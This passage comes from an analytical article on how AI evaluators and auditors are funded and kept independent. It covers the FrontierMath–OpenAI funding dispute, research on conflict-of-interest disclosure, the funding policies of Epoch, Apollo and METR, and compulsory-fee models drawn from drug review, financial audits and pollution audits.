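A contractor who had worked on the benchmark then complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. The contractor argued that before people agree to do work, they should know whether it might help a company build more capable models.

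Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

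Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing who had paid or that OpenAI could see most of the data. Epoch later gave a slightly different account, saying the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but not to name OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it only when o3 was about to appear.

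The two accounts are compatible if the contract mainly barred Epoch from naming OpenAI. But in that case Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, and it says it told only some of them.

OpenAI's access could have distorted the score if the company had trained a model on the answers, which it had promised only verbally not to do. OpenAI could also have tested many experimental versions of a model on the problems and kept the methods that raised the score. The benchmark would then have guided the model's development even if none of the problems appeared in the training data. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Outsiders had no way to check this, and OpenAI's rivals did not have the same access.

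Epoch's main safeguard, the set of 50 problems with hidden solutions, was not ready. Besiroglu referred to it in his apology as though it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said that Epoch was still developing it and had not verified the 25% score. The mathematician personally believed the score was genuine.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that anyone cheated. But anyone who relied on the December figure would have expected too much of the product.

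#### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell contributors about company funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly without being asked. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its donors and clients. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have worked with it, and in 2026 its projects with OpenAI included an audit of the FrontierMath data. Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

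The list gives amounts for nearly all the donations but for none of the company contracts, and it may leave out contracts under $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI is a client but not whether it supplies 2% or 20% of Epoch's income, and that percentage is more useful than the client's name for judging Epoch's independence.

A newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has a better ownership arrangement because Epoch AI alone owns it, according to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*. It consists of unsolved problems whose answers a computer program can check, for example by testing whether a proposed object has the required properties. Anyone can buy access to the checking programs, although OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch in July 2026.

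A buyer can still use those programs to guide its model development. But rivals can buy the same access, the public knows who has bought it, and models cannot memorise answers that nobody has found.

### The limits of disclosure

Many researchers who receive company money may not disclose it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than 1,000 recipients of Meta funding or fellowships on the company's research blog. The count included only awards from open competitions, not grants Meta arranged informally. They then searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, and found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Facebook or Meta as a funder.

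The gap between these two numbers is a good reason to investigate, but it can't be turned into a rate of non-disclosure, because one number counts people and the other counts papers. Suppose each of 1,000 funded people wrote two papers with Meta's money, and each paper had two funded authors. That would make 1,000 papers, so 472 acknowledgements would mean that more than half had failed to disclose the funding. If only half of those people published anything, and each wrote one paper alone, there would be 500 papers, and nearly all would have disclosed it. The index may also miss acknowledgements that publishers recorded badly.

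Individual cases are stronger evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers whose authors acknowledged industry funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. Some academics with substantial funding from a company also edited or reviewed research relevant to it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that researchers regard such ties as irrelevant to their work, and do not think these people were hiding anything. They recommend that journals ask about conflicts several times during publication, penalise people who fail to report them, and share a database of conflicts so that a tie declared to one journal is visible to the others.

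Even full disclosure can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In some of the pairs with a conflict of interest, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

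| Adviser's incentive | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | About $16 |
| A high estimate | No | About $20 |
| A high estimate | Yes | About $24 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about their conflict of interest. They may have expected the estimator to discount their advice, or felt that fair warning gave them permission to exaggerate. Estimators did discount the advice, but not enough, and they ended up worse off than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

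Readers of safety reports have the same difficulty. If a nonprofit discloses that company A pays it and then reports that A's model misbehaves in 10% of tests, a cautious reader might suspect that the true figure is higher, but cannot tell from the disclosure whether to assume 11% or 20%.

But disclosure would probably work better in AI safety than it did in the coin experiment. The advisers were anonymous and had no reputation to lose, whereas an evaluator publishes under its own name and others can often test the same model. Disclosure can also influence which conflicts people accept. In a later experiment, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid the conflict, and more of them did so when they would have to disclose it. Similarly, Epoch might have insisted on a different contract with OpenAI if it had known from the start that it would have to publish the terms. Besiroglu said afterwards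 that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

### Terms for accepting money

A recipient can also limit what a company gets for its money. The Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016 to work with civil society groups, takes corporate money only as general support. A company therefore can't pay for a particular report, choose its topic, or withhold the last instalment because it dislikes a draft.

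Losing general support would still affect the whole organisation. The companies are also members of the Partnership, so they can influence its work without attaching conditions to their funding. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 and said it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite approach and prefers payment for specific work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in older industries. Apollo generally asks for the market price but rejects payments that depend on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff members with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

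The ban on grants makes sense because a grant has no market price. If a company pays $500,000 for an evaluation that normally costs $500,000, outsiders can see what it bought. If the company also gives a $2 million grant for general research, it's much harder to tell whether the grant is generosity, a reward for the last report or an advance on the next one.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts, including financial dependence. These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular answer, but as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the evaluator may still want another contract. It could soften a report to win one without breaking either rule.

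Shares are a particular problem in AI because many of the best experts own them in the companies being audited. Excluding all these experts could leave too few people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the person leading an audit should own no shares in the audited company, but that other team members may if they disclose them. Someone who recently left the company could advise on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

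FAR.AI tries to protect itself by having several donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says this helps the organization stay independent while it works with AI companies and governments, and survive changes in funding. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, so it will also have more salaries to pay.

The number of donors matters less than how much the largest one gives and whether the donors would leave together. A group with five equal donors loses 20% of its income if one leaves, but if one of the five gives 80%, the group could lose most of its staff when that donor leaves. FAR.AI has not said how much each of its five principal supporters gave. Jaan Tallinn has funded two of them, as the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and as a donor to the AI Safety Fund.

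### Limits on income from one client

Accountants have more precise rules about dependence. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. They cite rules from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which revised its global code in 2021, and the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain.

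Under the international code, if a client of wide public interest, such as a listed company or bank, supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client. The British standard is stricter. A firm may not audit a listed company that regularly supplies more than 10% of the firm's fees, and the limit for most other clients is 15%.

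An accounting firm can meet these limits because thousands of companies need audits. An AI evaluator has only a handful of possible clients at the frontier. If it had no other income and all its clients paid the same, it would need at least seven to keep each one below 15%, and eleven to keep each one below 10%.

An evaluator could also find income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough audit, in which the auditors rely mainly on their own evidence instead of the company's statements, might cost $1 million or more. The table shows what an evaluator would need if it audited four companies a year.

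| Fee per company | Limit per client | Minimum total income | Minimum from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 15% | $4m | $1.6m |
| $600,000 | 10% | $6m | $3.6m |
| $1m | 15% | $6.7m | $2.7m |
| $1m | 10% | $10m | $6m |

A specialist nonprofit with a $3 million budget could not take on an extra $1 million client as easily as a large accounting firm could. Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small enough to risk depending directly on the companies they assess. A strict income limit could therefore push the work towards general firms that know less about AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could stay under the limit by serving other AI companies.

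Nonprofits usually get the rest of their income from donors, and one donor can supply a larger share than any client. Since 2022, Epoch has received about $50 million in donations whose amounts it publishes, and about $48 million of that (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total leaves out small gifts and company contracts, so Coefficient's share of all Epoch's income is lower. Still, capping each source at 15% of income would probably rule out Coefficient's support long before it affected a contract with OpenAI.

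Coefficient doesn't sell AI models, so Epoch's dependence on it creates less of a conflict of interest when Epoch tests one. But a limit only on company funding would let a nonprofit depend entirely on a single philanthropist. An income limit also wouldn't cover free model access, which might never appear in a nonprofit's accounts.

### Refusing company money

METR reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, which is stricter than any percentage limit. It also refuses gifts from people who work at frontier companies.

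METR was once open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, including those it evaluated, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts together made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" cover employees who give shares to a charitable fund and later advise it where to send the money, as many wealthy donors do.

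Under the current ban, METR no longer has to decide which employees are senior enough for their gifts to be a problem, or track whether their combined gifts are approaching a limit. But METR also gives up a source of money that could grow very quickly if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares.

In its conflict-of-interest policy for assessments of companies, METR says that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority. It commits to reducing conflicts where it can and to disclosing in each report any that remain. These disclosures can tell readers about conflicts that a general list of funders on a website would not show, such as a team member having previously worked for the company under review.

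METR relies on foundations, individual donors and pooled funds instead of company money, with some support from the UK AI Security Institute. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which the conference organisation TED runs. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

Some of these donors have an indirect interest in AI companies. METR receives money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and the fund's main donor, Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR refuses gifts from a junior engineer at an AI company but can accept them from an investor with a large stake, who could lose far more from a damaging report. The engineer may have closer contact with the people METR is assessing, which is a reasonable ground for treating the two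 differently, but the rule still allows donations from people with a financial interest in the companies.

METR also accepts a great deal of free model use from companies, for engineering and general research as well as for evaluations, so it depends on those companies even between assessments. Paying for its own model use would make METR more independent but would use up donations that now pay researchers.

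#### What refusal costs

An evaluator that refuses fees has to raise the same money from donors. At the rough price Brundage and colleagues give, four of the more thorough audits a year would bring in at least $4 million. If donors pay instead, charitable money covers a business expense of some very rich companies, and other safety groups may go unfunded. Epoch charges its partners at least as much as industry consultants do, partly to avoid subsidising those partners.

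Other evaluators may also find it hard to refuse company money. METR is well known and attracts many donors, but a new evaluator may have to accept a company contract or close. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI safety. If all of them had to depend on philanthropy, the field would probably grow more slowly, and donors would decide which risks anyone examined.

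Refusing company money is easier for groups that don't need access to unreleased models. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies and argues for stricter regulation, has refused corporate donations since 2022. It can do much of its work from laws, court records, company filings and interviews. A company that dislikes its conclusions can't cancel a grant and has little access to withdraw.

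AI Now also gains more credibility from refusing company money than a technical evaluator might. Readers can partly check a benchmark result by rerunning the test, but they can't check an argument about whether a merger should go ahead that way. If the author's employer received money from one of the merging companies, even a sound argument would be easy to dismiss.

Refusing company money does not make an organisation neutral. AI Now's donors may like research that criticises large companies, and METR's donors may expect evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. The benefit is that neither organisation has to ask a company it studies to fund next year's salaries.

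### Fees that companies cannot withdraw

Evaluators could take a company's money without having to please it if the company had to pay for outside scrutiny whatever the result. Brundage and colleagues mention several possible arrangements, including an industry levy, a fund managed by a regulator, and payment by insurers or large business customers. They do not choose between them because there is so little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Several of the researchers work for evaluators, which would gain business if audits became normal.

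#### Drug reviews

American drug companies already pay a fee of this kind. They can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and since 1992 they have had to help pay for its reviews. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. The company pays when it applies, so the amount doesn't depend on the decision. It also can't choose its reviewer or apply to a more lenient agency instead.

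No single company can punish the FDA for a rejection, but the industry has influence as a group. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work reviewing human drugs, and the law that authorises them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Many of these are deadlines, such as completing 90% of standard reviews within ten months.

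Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008) that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the fees made reviews faster and somewhat less safe, even though they did not secure approval for any particular drug. AI companies would have an even stronger interest in speed, since they release new models every few months. If a law charged them a fee but gave evaluators only two weeks, the money could fund many shallow tests.

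#### Financial audits

Financial auditing also has a compulsory fee, but it doesn't go to the auditors. Publicly traded American companies must hire an outside auditor, which they choose and pay directly. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon collapsed as well.

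In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also put a committee of independent directors in charge of choosing the auditor and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Listed companies must fund the oversight board, broadly in proportion to their market value, so none can cut the board's funding because of a critical inspection.

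A compulsory fee protects the inspectors' income but not necessarily their loyalty. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect, so KPMG could review those audits again before the inspectors arrived. A compulsory fee would not have prevented this, because the inspectors were interested in future jobs. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty over this and other misconduct. Brundage and colleagues recommend an oversight board for AI auditors too, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

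#### Taking the choice of auditor away

The best test of a stronger system is an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes the experiment. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

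Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected honest reports. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment method alone mattered. An AI audit would also be harder to repeat than a smoke measurement, particularly if it depended on interviews or on a training run that had already finished.

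A similar system for AI could work as follows.

1. A law would charge every frontier AI company a fee based on its size. If six companies each had revenue of $20 billion, a fee of 0.01% would raise $2 million from each and $12 million in total. That would pay for about two of the $1 million audits per company each year.
2. A public body would collect the fees and assign the auditors, so that a company could not look for a lenient one.
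3. The auditor would receive a fixed price for a complete report, whatever it concluded.
4. A second auditor would repeat a random sample of the tests, and the public body would stop assigning work to auditors whose results were repeatedly wrong.

Companies would then have a reason to influence the public body instead of the auditors. They might press for a lower fee, a narrow definition of an audit or the appointment of a friendly director. These efforts would be more visible than a decision not to renew a contract, but the companies would probably want the same things, as drug companies do when they seek faster reviews.

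#### What AI laws require

Some AI laws require outside audits but leave companies to pay for them. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a rule requiring employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain hiring software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the rule covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken it.

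Rules for frontier models have been weaker on this point. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any.

The European Union comes closer through its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must obtain independent evaluations unless they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but it makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that many developers had signed, but not Meta or the Chinese companies. The code leaves each company to find its own evaluator and does not create a shared fund to pay for evaluations.

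The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to help. These experts do not need to win business from the company whose model they evaluate. The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, already pays METR under a publicly funded contract to develop methods for assessing whether people could lose control of an AI system.
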